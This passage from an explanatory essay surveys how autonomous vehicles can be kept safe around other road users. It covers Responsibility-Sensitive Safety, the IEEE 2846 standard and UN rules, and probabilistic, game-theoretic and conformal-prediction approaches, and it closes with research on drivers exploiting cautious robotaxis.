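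At a junction, the situation is safe if the car without priority can still stop before it enters. The car with priority can drive normally, but even on a green light it must brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to do so. Similarly, if a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing against a red signal, the car may assume that they will stay on the pavement. If they step out while the car can still stop, it must brake, but if they step out too late for that, the car is not responsible for hitting them.

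The fourth rule covers what the car can't see. A car could never pull out past a building if it had to allow for a hidden car coming at any speed, so RSS lets it creep forward on the assumption that hidden cars keep to a reasonable maximum speed. On a motorway, the car in front could block the view of a stationary one. A car at 30 m/s needs 45 metres to stop even if it brakes at 10 m/s², and drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS therefore lets a car assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it.

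All of these calculations are pairwise, meaning that the car works out its duty towards each neighbour separately. It then obeys the strictest limit. Ten neighbours require ten short calculations, whereas the pursuit game of the first view needs far more computation with every number added to the state.

Pairwise rules work only if a car's duties can't conflict. Suppose a car also had a duty to speed up when another approached fast from behind. If the car ahead braked at the same moment, the car in the middle would have to speed up and slow down at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid such conflicts by making only the rear car responsible for keeping its distance, but the basic rules then give a car little to do about a tailgater.

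### One compliant car, or all of them

If a car complies, the theorem guarantees that it will never hit the car ahead from behind on a single-lane road, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Within those limits, the car's own compliance is enough to prevent the collision, even if the driver ahead is drunk, distracted or braking out of spite.

No matching theorem guarantees that others won't hit the compliant car. Suppose it meets a wrong-way driver in its lane, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s. If both can be relied on to brake at 4 m/s², the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, about 131 metres. If the other driver doesn't brake at all, the compliant car can brake to a stop from that distance at 8 m/s², but the other car will hit it about a second and a half later unless the compliant car can get out of the lane.

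In such cases, RSS makes a claim about responsibility. An agent is *responsible* for an accident if it failed to respond properly. If nothing blocks the view, at least one of the two parties to any collision must have failed, so a compliant car is never responsible, though this is partly a matter of definition. If something does block the view, it is possible that neither party is responsible. For example, if the car in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the car behind may be unable to stop. It was entitled to assume that the swerving driver had kept a safe distance, and the swerving driver wasn't in the crash.

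If every road user complies, there are no collisions, a result Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". The proof applies the same induction to every pair of road users and relies on their duties never conflicting. It also covers road users hidden from each other, because whoever is blocking the view has duties to both.

The condition is hard to meet because human drivers and pedestrians have to comply as well. The theorem does not cover encounters in which one of them breaks the rules.

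### The rules as a contract

Hasuo rebuilt RSS to make its logic clearer. Each rule pairs a condition with a proper response. A car must be able to check the condition from present quantities such as speeds and positions. If the condition holds, the response must not lead to a collision later. The car can therefore establish that the response is safe by checking the condition now.

The proof uses the five common-sense rules as assumptions about what others will do. A second requirement makes the agent obey the rules too, so that others can make the same assumptions about it. Hasuo compares this to a contract. The proof also has to exclude some events that no rule covers, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that hits the car ahead and stops it instantly.

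A complete safety proof for a whole car would need a rule for every driving situation, and Hasuo admits that the number of situations is huge. It is more practical to let an ordinary planner drive while a simple supervisor monitors the RSS condition. When the condition is about to fail, the supervisor takes over and carries out the proper response. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to understand how the planner works, and *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on it. According to *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024), many developers use RSS only as an extra check of this kind.

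Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018), in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, use a similar division of labour, running a safety planner alongside one that expects cooperation. They agree that no car can make itself absolutely safe, but they think Mobileye's planning method doesn't fully cover situations where two paths cross and either driver could go first. Frequent replanning can correct small errors about how another car will move, but a wrong guess about who goes first leads to a completely different future.

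### What the fifth rule adds

The other rules barely cover what to do after someone else has broken them. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when one cuts in 15 metres ahead of the other and brakes at 8 m/s². The basic rules place the duty on the driver who cut in, who should have stopped moving across, but the fifth rule gives the car behind a duty too.

To apply it, the car first predicts that the offender will keep the same acceleration until it stops. It then looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if that prediction is right, ends the dangerous situation and respects its duties to everybody else. If there is one, the car must take it.

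In this example, with half a second to respond, the car behind would crash if it braked at 4 m/s². Braking at 8 m/s² leaves 5 metres to spare, so it has to brake that hard. If the other car had cut in only 8 metres ahead, the two would collide at a closing speed of about 14 km/h even with braking at 8 m/s², unless the car behind could also swerve.

This improves on a rule that only assigns blame, but it remains a best effort, because the prediction fails if the offender swerves a second time. The duty also begins only once the situation is dangerous and the other party has failed to respond, so a car with a green light and a clear view need not slow down in case somebody runs the red.

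The fifth rule also requires a manoeuvre only when it avoids the collision altogether, so read literally, it doesn't require the car to brake to soften a crash it can't prevent. The careful driver at the start had slowed down and so made an unavoidable crash milder, which was valuable, but the rule would not have required it. A sensible manufacturer would add a duty to reduce the harm of unavoidable crashes.

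### Blameless and still in a crash

Passengers mostly want to avoid being hurt, and a car that is never to blame can still be in a lot of crashes. Suppose, for illustration, that other people cause half of the fatal crashes a typical car is in. A car that never causes a fatal crash, but prevents none of the ones others cause, would have half the typical risk. To reach the thousandfold reduction that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will expect, it would also have to prevent 99.8% of the crashes that others cause, and RSS doesn't guarantee anything close to that.

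Cirace's argument against the ruling in *Jackson v. Leach* also applies here. Uncertainty about other drivers is a reason to take extra care whenever doing so is easy, and much of that care is easy for a computer, which can monitor the road continuously without fatigue.

A defender of RSS can reply that responsibility is the part of the problem a manufacturer controls. Hasuo adds that unclear liability exposes manufacturers to unexpected and excessive claims and may keep useful cars off the road. That is a good reason to draw a clear line between a car's duties and other people's, but the line doesn't measure risk. A regulator who wants to know how often people will be hurt has to count all crashes, including those the car isn't responsible for.

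RSS does lower risk as well as blame, though. A car that keeps 40 metres from the car in front will avoid crashes that a tailgater would have had, including crashes that a reckless driver ahead would have started. The objection is only to treating a proof that the car won't be to blame for a crash as proof that it is safe enough.

### Who sets the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers in the formula, because those numbers determine what drivers may assume about each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts, so a gap that is rude in one city may be normal in another.

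IEEE, an engineers' association, addressed part of this problem in standard 2846, published in April 2022. The standard lists common driving situations and, for each, which aspects of other road users' movement a car's safety model must assume limits on. When the car is following another vehicle, for example, the model must assume a maximum for how hard that vehicle can brake. When the car is driving alongside one, the model must assume a maximum sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. The overview gives these limits as symbols, without values (IEEE, 2022). A later guide covers how to choose and check the values (IEEE, 2024).

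When IEEE was finishing the standard, it found only two official values for these assumptions. A German rule lets automated cars assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². UN rules on automated lane keeping treat any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency. Under the German figure, the car in the worked example would have to stay 45 metres behind the vehicle in front instead of 40.

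The standard covers behaviour that is *reasonably foreseeable*, which IEEE defines as technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition can include a very wide range of behaviour. IEEE's review of research found an average speed of 1.8 m/s for jaywalkers in one study and a maximum of 12.4 m/s in another set of studies, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed. A pedestrian 10 metres from the car's path would need more than five seconds to reach it at the first speed and less than one at the second. Someone therefore has to decide how many of the fastest pedestrians the assumed speed limit should exclude.

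Foreseeable behaviour includes some unlawful behaviour. Drivers run red lights at a measurable rate, and the standard includes situations in which drivers violate the right of way and pedestrians cross against the signal. A manufacturer that follows the standard therefore can't assume that everyone obeys the law.

IEEE's working group states that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system and doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction. These errors matter as much as the limits do. In the worked example, a sensor that overstates the gap by 5 metres uses up as much room as a car ahead that brakes at 10 m/s² when the model allowed for 8.

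### The drivers outside the limits

Reckless drivers are, almost by definition, people who go outside reasonable limits. If the proof assumes that other drivers stay within those limits, it seems not to cover the drivers one should worry about.

How much this matters depends on what enforces the limit. The limit on the front car's braking is nearly physical, because tyres can grip a road only so hard. A driver can't easily break it, so the guarantee against hitting the car in front holds even if that car's driver is reckless or malicious. The limit on who enters a junction depends only on drivers' conduct, so a drunk driver can break it at any time. RSS is therefore strongest when a car is following another and weakest at crossings and against oncoming traffic.

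Widening the limits to cover more bad driving makes roads less usable. Assuming that the car ahead may stop instantly cuts traffic in the worked example's lane by about a third, and assuming that an oncoming car may cross over at any moment rules out normal driving on a two-lane road. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) states that RSS proofs in general need constraints on all the traffic participants as well as on the car itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would answer that any usable rule must leave some behaviour out, and the example of the boxed-in car suggests that they are right. The claim for a compliant car should therefore be that it is safe against a stated list of behaviours, and the list should be published with the claim.

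### What regulators have adopted

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards on top of them, with more detailed technical requirements.

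The regulators chose a standard close to the duty of care. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a draft that requires an automated system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relies on safety assurance, including the manufacturer's safety management system, instead of explicit performance metrics. The draft therefore seems to leave manufacturers to justify much of what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped regulators would set.

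How a manufacturer should apply the careful-driver standard was still under discussion in 2026. A British proposal in May, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they determine that level of safety and allow for differences between countries. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or set out the behaviour expected of the car. RSS would fit the second approach more naturally.

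The careful-driver standard may require more than RSS does. On a road where cars have priority, RSS lets a car pass people on the pavement at normal speed, on the assumption that they will stay there. A competent and careful driver who sees children chasing a ball along that pavement slows down before any of them steps off the kerb.

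## The third view: weigh how others are likely to behave

In the third view, an agent estimates how likely each possible action by others is, and keeps the expected harm, or the chance of extreme harm, below a limit. A driver makes a similar judgement when slowing down for children chasing a ball. A child probably won't run out, but it is likely enough, and would be bad enough, to justify losing a few seconds.

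Worst-case planning and RSS both use a list of things others might do, so the agent either guards fully against an act, such as an oncoming car crossing the centre line, or makes no allowance for it in advance. An agent that uses probabilities can instead give rare, reckless acts a small weight, and a larger one late on a Saturday night, when more drivers are drunk.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the ideal version as an optimisation problem. The agent picks the plan u that minimises its cost J(u), subject to

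P(unsafe outcome under u) ≤ α

They call this ideal unattainable because nobody knows the true probabilities of what other people will do. A limit on the probability of a collision also treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) therefore combines the probability of a collision with its severity, in a calculation fast enough for a car to use while planning.

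Human drivers may forecast in a similar way. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) found in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that a simulated driver who forecasts from physics alone is too cautious, because any car in the next lane could swerve. So they made their driver expect others to follow the norms of the road until somebody breaks one. If an oncoming car drifts over the line, the simulated driver stops assuming that the car will follow the norms and considers further violations too.

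### A bet at a crossing

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for the delay when it yields at a crossing. When it goes, it loses 0 points if the other driver yields and 100 if they don't. If q is the chance that the other driver doesn't yield, the agent loses 100q points on average by going, so going is better only while q is below 1%.

A maximin agent yields every time, whatever q is, and loses 1,000 over a thousand crossings. An agent that trusts its forecast goes whenever it estimates q at less than 1%. If q is really 0.1%, this agent loses about 100 over the same thousand crossings, all of it in one crash. But if q is really 3% and the agent still estimates 0.1%, it crashes about 30 times and loses about 3,000. An agent that yields when it should have gone loses at most 1 per crossing, while one that goes when it should have yielded can lose up to 99.

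Forecasts help most when they distinguish dangerous drivers from safer ones. Suppose 90% of drivers approach slowly and fail to yield 0.01% of the time, while 10% approach fast and fail to yield 5% of the time. An agent that knows only the average failure rate, about 0.5%, always goes and has 509 crashes in 100,000 crossings. An agent that also looks at speed yields to the fast drivers and has 9 crashes. Its total loss is about a ninth of the maximin agent's.

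No designer would accept one crash in every hundred crossings. If a crash is a million times as bad as a delay, the agent should go only when q is below one in a million. A worse crash lowers that threshold, so the agent has to forecast even rarer events accurately.

### Opponents who are rational most of the time

Game theory can supply part of the forecast from what the other driver wants. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, assumes that an opponent acts rationally with a given probability and arbitrarily otherwise, and prepares for the worst in the arbitrary part. If only the opponent's rationality is in doubt, and ε is the chance of arbitrary play, a pair of strategies is an *ε-safe equilibrium* when

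1. with probability 1 − ε, the opponent plays a best response to the agent;
2. with probability ε, the opponent plays whatever gives the agent the lowest payoff;
3. the agent plays a best response to this mixture.

This is a Nash equilibrium when ε is 0, and the agent plays a maximin strategy when ε is 1. Ganzfried proved that every finite game has a safe equilibrium for every ε. The proof splits each player into a rational half and a hostile half, then applies Nash's existence theorem to the resulting four-player game. For any fixed ε below 1, finding a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

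Ganzfried's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, nobody gains or loses, and if neither does, each loses 10. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. The agent can keep to that strategy while ε is at most 0.1, because the rational opponent can go straight less often and keep the overall chance of meeting a driver who goes straight at 10%. Once ε passes 0.1, the agent should always swerve. In the crossing game, if rational drivers yield to a car that goes, the threshold is 1%.

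A safe equilibrium can still be dangerous for the agent. With ε at 0.05, Chicken has another safe equilibrium, in which the agent always goes straight and the opponent, when rational, always swerves. The agent then crashes in one game out of twenty.

The model also depends on ε, which the designer has to supply. Ganzfried suggests larger values where lives are at stake, as in driving, and points out that an "irrational" opponent may see the game differently. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, may value a few seconds far more than the agent supposes.

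*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) has each agent prepare for the worst mixture of behaviour within a chosen distance of what it expects. In the paper's example, a driverless car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross, and it can keep its speed, slow down or stop. In the Nash equilibrium that is best for the car, it keeps its speed and the family waits, which ends very badly if the family crosses after all. If both sides play maximin, the car stops and the family waits, so neither makes progress. With a suitable distance, the car slows down and the family waits. Slowing down delays the car only a little and leaves it room for an emergency manoeuvre.

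### Penalising payoffs that depend on others

An average can look good even when it includes a rare disaster. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two cars, each stuck behind a slow tractor.

| | Other stays in lane | Other overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in lane | 5, 5 | 0, 20 |
| Agent overtakes | 20, 0 | −50, −50 |

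If the other car overtakes 1% of the time, overtaking pays the agent 19.3 on average and staying pays 4.95. An agent that considers only averages will overtake. Slumbers and colleagues have the agent maximise

r = E − γV

where E is the expected payoff, V is the variance in payoff that comes from the other's choices, and γ sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. Here V is about 48.5 for overtaking and 0.25 for staying, so the agent stays in its lane if γ is above about 0.3.

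In a *risk-averse equilibrium*, each agent's strategy maximises r against the other's. Each strategy must also give every action at least a small probability, so that each agent allows for the other's mistakes. Slumbers and colleagues proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium. They also proved that, against a given opponent, for any average payoff the agent wants, some value of γ achieves it with the least possible variance.

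They then trained simulated cars on a version of the overtaking scene with oncoming traffic. Each new driving policy was trained to respond to a mixture of earlier ones, and the choice of equilibrium determined the mixture. The cars trained with Nash equilibria overtook immediately and crashed in an average of 39.5 out of 50 test runs. The risk-averse cars waited for the oncoming lane to clear and crashed in an average of 5.5. Despite waiting, they also scored higher on average, 4.36 against 0.85.

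But both cars in each run had the same kind of training, either cautious or bold, so the experiment doesn't show how a cautious car fares against a bold one. Slumbers and colleagues mixed risk-averse and Nash players in a hunting game, where players can catch a stag together or gather plants alone. The risk-averse players gathered plants and stayed safe, while the stag repeatedly caught Nash players who had expected help. A car in traffic, though, seldom has an option like gathering plants, which doesn't depend on a partner.

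Measuring risk by variance also penalises unexpectedly good outcomes, a flaw that Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 5 except for one time in a hundred, when it gives 75. The second can never do worse, but with γ at 0.3 it scores −8.9 to the first action's 5, so the agent rejects it. *Conditional value at risk*, the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases, avoids this problem by ignoring the good outcomes.

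### Estimating a one-in-a-million collision

To limit the chance of a crash, a designer has to estimate it. Counting crashes in ordinary simulations works badly when crashes are rare. If one run in two million ends in a crash, it takes two million runs on average to see one.

Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, break the rare event into a series of more common ones:

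1. Draw six nested ellipses around each car. The cars reach a new level of danger each time a smaller pair of ellipses touches, and they have collided when the smallest pair does.
2. Start 100 simulated runs and record the share that reach the first level before time runs out.
3. Drop the runs that didn't reach it, copy the others until there are 100 again, and continue from where they were.
4. Repeat this for each level, then multiply the six shares together.

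If a tenth of the runs get through each level, the estimate is one in a million, from only 600 partial runs.

In their test case, two self-driving cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road both move into the middle lane. Only one can notice the other, and only at close range. If that car calculates that a collision is ten seconds away or less, it returns to its own lane. Zaker and colleagues chose the settings so that the cars would crash if neither noticed the other. With the smallest zone of awareness they tried, the estimated risk was 1.9 in 10,000. Making the zone about 10% longer and wider reduced the risk to 5.4 in 10 million, roughly 350 times lower. Ordinary simulation estimated the risk as zero in the three rarest cases. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), from a competition for verification software, uses the same lane change as a benchmark.

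This is a large direct effect of one car's caution, since the other car never reacts. But the estimate is only as reliable as the simulation, which includes small random disturbances to the cars' motion but no drunk drivers. If a real car's sensor failed once in 10,000 lane changes, those failures could easily affect safety more than everything in the simulation.

Designers of software agents face a similar problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model's own random choices lead to particular events, some as rare as one in a billion. The method alters the model so that the event happens more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. It measures the risk from the agent's own randomness but doesn't cover what other agents might do.

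### What forecasts miss

Reckless driving is rare, so an agent sees little of it. If the agent has never seen anyone fail to yield, it needs about 300 crossings before it can be 95% confident that q is below 1%. To be as confident that q is below one in a million, it needs about three million crossings, and all of them must resemble the one it is about to make. Schumann and colleagues note that driving data contain few examples of people avoiding crashes, which makes this behaviour hard to learn from data alone.

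Even predictors designed for rare situations get some of them wrong. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that predicted forward motion for a car that was unexpectedly reversing on a two-way road.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, measured how much less accurate predictors become when conditions change. They took about 45,000 scenes recorded by Waymo and held back the 15% with the most bystanders, meaning road users who had no bearing on what the car did. They then deleted the bystanders from those scenes and tested the predictors on them. The average error in final position was 21% higher than on familiar scenes, and the predictors missed 26% more often, although deleting irrelevant road users should make little difference. When they split the scenes at random instead,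 both differences were about 1% or less. In *LongComp* (2025), new combinations of driving situations raised average error by 5.0% in one setting and 14.7% in another.

Even increases of this size can matter at the crossing, where the agent needs to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 3% chance. A predictor with a small average error can still estimate 0.1% when the true chance is 3%.

Forecasts also get worse the further ahead they extend. Alcorn and Hammad (2025), in *Situational Awareness for Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Interactions Under Uncertainty*, had an agent on a grid predict another agent's moves, and its forecasts stayed within the study's risk limit for only seven steps. The other agent followed a fixed policy, so it should have been easier to predict than a person.

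An agent could learn to recognise when its forecasts are unreliable. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a way of detecting unfamiliar conditions, including new cities, rain and snow, and manoeuvres missing from the training data. When the detector flags such conditions, the agent could fall back on a worst-case rule such as passive safety. This works only if something looks unusual early enough for the agent to respond, and a driver about to run a red light may look ordinary.

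### Deciding as late as possible

An agent can also rely less on its forecast by deciding later. The careful driver at the start needed about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Until the car is that close to the crossing, the driver can keep going and still have room to stop, and by then it will often be clear whether the other car is going to brake. If the driver slows to 30 km/h, the decision can wait until the crossing is 9 metres away.

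*Contingency planners* do this systematically. They prepare a plan for each likely future, but all the plans start with the same moves. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a single short-term path for all plausible futures and lets the plans branch later. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates how long the car can delay branching and still have a way through in every predicted case. In *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the planner builds a tree of the other driver's possible moves, including reactions to the agent, and minimises the expected cost over the tree.

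These planners reduce the harm from forecasting errors, but they prepare only for futures that a person or model has predicted. If no branch of the plan covers the other car reversing, the agent has no plan for it. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, finds that most existing schemes don't explicitly account for road users hidden from view. Once the agent's car passes the last point at which it can stop, its safety depends on a forecast again.

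### Bounds that assume little about the distribution

Some methods limit the chance of harm without assuming any particular distribution. Lavaei, Di Lillo and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Estimation of Collision Risks for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with a danger score that depends on the vehicles' positions and speeds. The score is at most s at the start and at least c in any collision. If the score is B now, its average at the next step is at most κB + m, where κ is below 1. As long as c is at least m/(1 − κ), the chance of a collision within T steps is no more than

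1 − (1 − s/c)(1 − m/c)^T

If s is a thousandth of c, m is a ten-thousandth of c and T is 100, the limit is about 1.1%. Lavaei and colleagues fit such scores to samples of how vehicles move, without knowing the vehicles' mechanics or the distribution of the noise, and applied the method to a line of 100 vehicles. The limit holds, with a stated level of confidence, if the vehicles keep behaving as they did in the samples. That assumption is reasonable for vehicles running fixed software, but less so for people.

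*Conformal prediction* draws a safety margin around a forecast. The designer records, say, 1,000 encounters and notes how far each person strayed from their predicted path. For a 90% guarantee, the margin is the 901st smallest of these errors. The next person has at least a 90% chance of staying within the margin, whatever the distribution of errors, provided the next encounter happens under the same conditions as the recorded ones.

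The agent itself can break that condition, because having a margin changes how it drives and people react to the change. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) makes this objection to fixed margins. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the problem with a simulated pedestrian who moved away from the car and a forecast that ignored this reaction. When they calibrated the margin only once, the share of pedestrians who stayed inside it fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%. The guarantee no longer held, although a pedestrian who steps outside the margin to avoid a car has not been hit.

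The solution is to update the margin in rounds. After each round, the new margin is the error just measured plus an allowance for how far people's paths could shift when the car's plan changes. The margin shrank to about 0.78 metres while still meeting the 90% target. The designer needs a limit on how strongly people react to calculate the allowance, so the method still assumes a limit on conduct, as RSS does, although it drops assumptions about the distribution.

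Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, studied the same problem with simulated vehicles that had to get past each other. In the two-vehicle tests, only one vehicle used a margin, and the designers allowed vehicles to stray outside it 15% of the time. In the three-vehicle tests, all three used a margin, and the designers lowered the limit to 10%.

| Vehicles | Method | Outside the margin | Collisions | Reached goal safely |
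|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No margin | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two | Margin set once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Predictor and margin updated in rounds | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three | No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three | Margin set once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three | Predictor and margin updated in rounds | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

The margin set once was too wide with two vehicles, which sometimes brought each other to a standstill, and too narrow with three. A designer therefore can't fix the problem just by making every margin a little wider. Updating in rounds did better overall but led to a few collisions in the two-vehicle tests. The margins also may not settle. With three vehicles, when Binny and Dixit updated the margin but not the predictor, the margins began to change again in extra rounds.

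The target failure rates in these experiments were 10% or 15%, far above what anyone would accept on a road. Under the formula Binny and Dixit use, guaranteeing at most one failure in a thousand requires at least 999 recorded encounters, and one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer recordings, the margin is infinite and the agent can't move. The guarantee also requires the people in those recordings to react to the car as the next person will, which is harder to ensure once people have had time to learn how it behaves.

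## The fourth view: others may take advantage of a cautious agent

People who share a road with driverless cars for long enough may learn that the cars always give way. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, an Austin driver says she goes ahead of Waymo's driverless taxis at stop signs even when they got there first, because she is sure they will stop, and this makes each trip a little quicker for her. If many drivers do the same, the care they stop taking at the junction may exceed the care the taxis add.

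Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, argue that everyone can be at greater risk when people take advantage of a cautious machine. They criticize machines that plan for the worst, as in the first view, and are therefore cautious in every encounter. They model what people learn from meeting such machines repeatedly, and use this to quantify how the machines' caution changes people's behavior.

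### Two cars on a narrow road

In the model, a person and a machine meet, and each is either cautious or aggressive for the whole encounter. Their choices determine each one's reward and the risk of a crash. In each cell of the table below, the person's reward comes first, then the machine's, then the risk.

| | Machine cautious | Machine aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Person cautious | 65.5, 65.5; 0.00078 | 17.9, 96.8; 0.00109 |
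| Person aggressive | 96.8, 17.9; 0.00109 | −69.2, −69.2; 0.00147 |

The numbers come from a simulation of two vehicles passing each other on a narrow paved road with gravel beside it. Two cautious vehicles slow down and pass on the paved part. If only one is aggressive, it drives down the middle of the road at full speed and forces the other to drive very slowly on the gravel. Two aggressive vehicles pass at full speed with almost no room between them, and small steering errors can send either onto the gravel, where a vehicle going too fast may crash. The reward is the distance a vehicle covers, minus a penalty for the fuel it burns to accelerate.

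The rewards have the same pattern as Chicken, the game that Ganzfried used. Aggression gives a higher reward against a cautious party (96.8 instead of 65.5), and caution gives a higher reward against an aggressive one (17.9 instead of −69.2). Zhang and colleagues add a risk that people don't take into account. Crashes are too rare for drivers to estimate their frequency from experience, and drivers who have had one may no longer be driving, so they can't apply what they learned. A machine, however, can draw on the records of a whole fleet.

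### How people learn

Let m be the share of encounters in which the machine is cautious, and n the share in which the person is. A cautious person earns 65.5m + 17.9(1 − m) on average, and an aggressive one earns 96.8m − 69.2(1 − m). The advantage of being cautious is the difference between them:

α = 87.2 − 118.5m

People drift towards the behaviour with the higher payoff. Since nobody knows exactly how, Zhang and colleagues take three standard rules from evolutionary game theory and allow any mixture of them. Under *replicator dynamics*, people copy others who are doing better, and n changes at the rate αn(1 − n). Change is slow when nearly everyone behaves the same way, because there are few people to copy. Under *Smith dynamics*, people compare the two options directly, so n changes at the rate αn when aggression has the higher payoff and α(1 − n) when caution does. Under *Brown–Nash–von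 Neumann dynamics*, they compare each option with the average payoff, which gives rates of αn² and α(1 − n)² in the same two cases.

Lemma 1 concerns a machine that always yields. The proof, which Zhang and colleagues give in a longer version of the paper, is short:

1. If the machine is always cautious, m is 1, and α is 65.5 − 96.8, or −31.3.
2. Under each of the three rules, n then falls whenever it is between 0 and 1, so it also falls under any mixture of them.
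3. It can't settle at any value above zero, because it would still be falling there. So n tends to zero, and in the end nobody yields to the machine.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If aggression always benefits people when a machine yields, and people do what benefits them, they will end up aggressive. Real drivers may also care about courtesy, or about what their passengers think of them. The lemma also does not cover risk, which depends on the last number in each cell.

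### The stop sign

Zhang and colleagues call the case in the table "Type A" and give a junction with stop signs as an example. If 90% of people are cautious when the machines arrive and the machines always yield, the risk starts at about 0.00081. It rises by about a third, to 0.00109, as people learn to push ahead.

Now suppose the machine yields less often. The advantage of caution, α, is zero when m is about 74%. Below that, people do better by being cautious, and eventually all of them are. A machine that yields just under 74% of the time then has a risk of

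0.74 × 0.00078 + 0.26 × 0.00109 ≈ 0.00086

which is about a fifth lower than if it always yielded. Going from 74% to 100% has a favourable direct effect, since the risk would fall from 0.00086 to 0.00078 if people stayed cautious. But the induced effect then raises it from 0.00078 to 0.00109, almost four times as much. This is the reversal that the formula for the induced effect allowed for.

If a machine never yields, people learn to yield to it every time, and the risk is 0.00109, the same as when the machine always yields and people never do. The risk is lower when the machine yields some of the time, because both parties are then often cautious in the same encounter.

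A fixed rate of yielding would be fragile, though. If the machine yields 73.5% of the time and people's real threshold is 70%, everyone becomes aggressive and the risk is about 0.00119, worse than if the machine had always yielded. So Zhang and colleagues have the machine adjust to what people are doing:

m = L − G(n* − n)

Here L is the threshold, n* is the share of cautious people the designer wants, and G is a positive number that sets how strongly the machine reacts. When the share of cautious people is below the target, the machine yields less. With G at 1 and a target of 100%, the same error in the threshold would leave about 96% of people cautious instead of none. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the threshold is right, people's behaviour converges to the target under any mixture of the three learning rules.

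The adjustment raises the risk at first. If 90% of people are cautious, the machine starts by yielding 64% of the time, at a risk of 0.00093, compared with a starting risk of 0.00081 for a machine that always yields. If only 10% of people were cautious, the machine would have to stop yielding altogether, and the risk would be about 0.00143 until people learned. During that period, the machine would be confronting aggressive drivers in order to change their behavior.

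### Where being taken advantage of is safer

Type A is the worst of four cases for a machine that always yields. The other three come from the same simulated road with different speeds, steering errors and fuel costs. Zhang and colleagues sort the cases by whether total reward is highest and risk is lowest when both parties are cautious or when only one is. In Type A, reward is highest and risk is lowest when both are cautious. In Type D, this happens when only one is. In Type B, reward is highest when both are cautious, but risk is lowest when only one is, and in Type C the reverse is true.

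| Type | Example | Risk if both are cautious | If one is | If neither is | People prefer caution if the machine yields less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop-sign junction | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | 0.00147 | 74% |
| B | Narrow road with falling rocks | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | 0.00172 | 95% |
| C | Changing lanes | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | 0.00150 | 1.4% |
| D | Changing lanes at high speed | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | 0.00077 | 17% |

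In Types B and D, the risk is lowest when exactly one party is cautious. On a road with falling rocks, two cautious drivers take longer to settle who goes first, so they are exposed to the rocks for longer. In fast traffic, slowing down to let somebody in can cause a crash. People who take advantage of the cautious agent in these cases make the encounter safer, by 9% in Type B and 23% in Type D.

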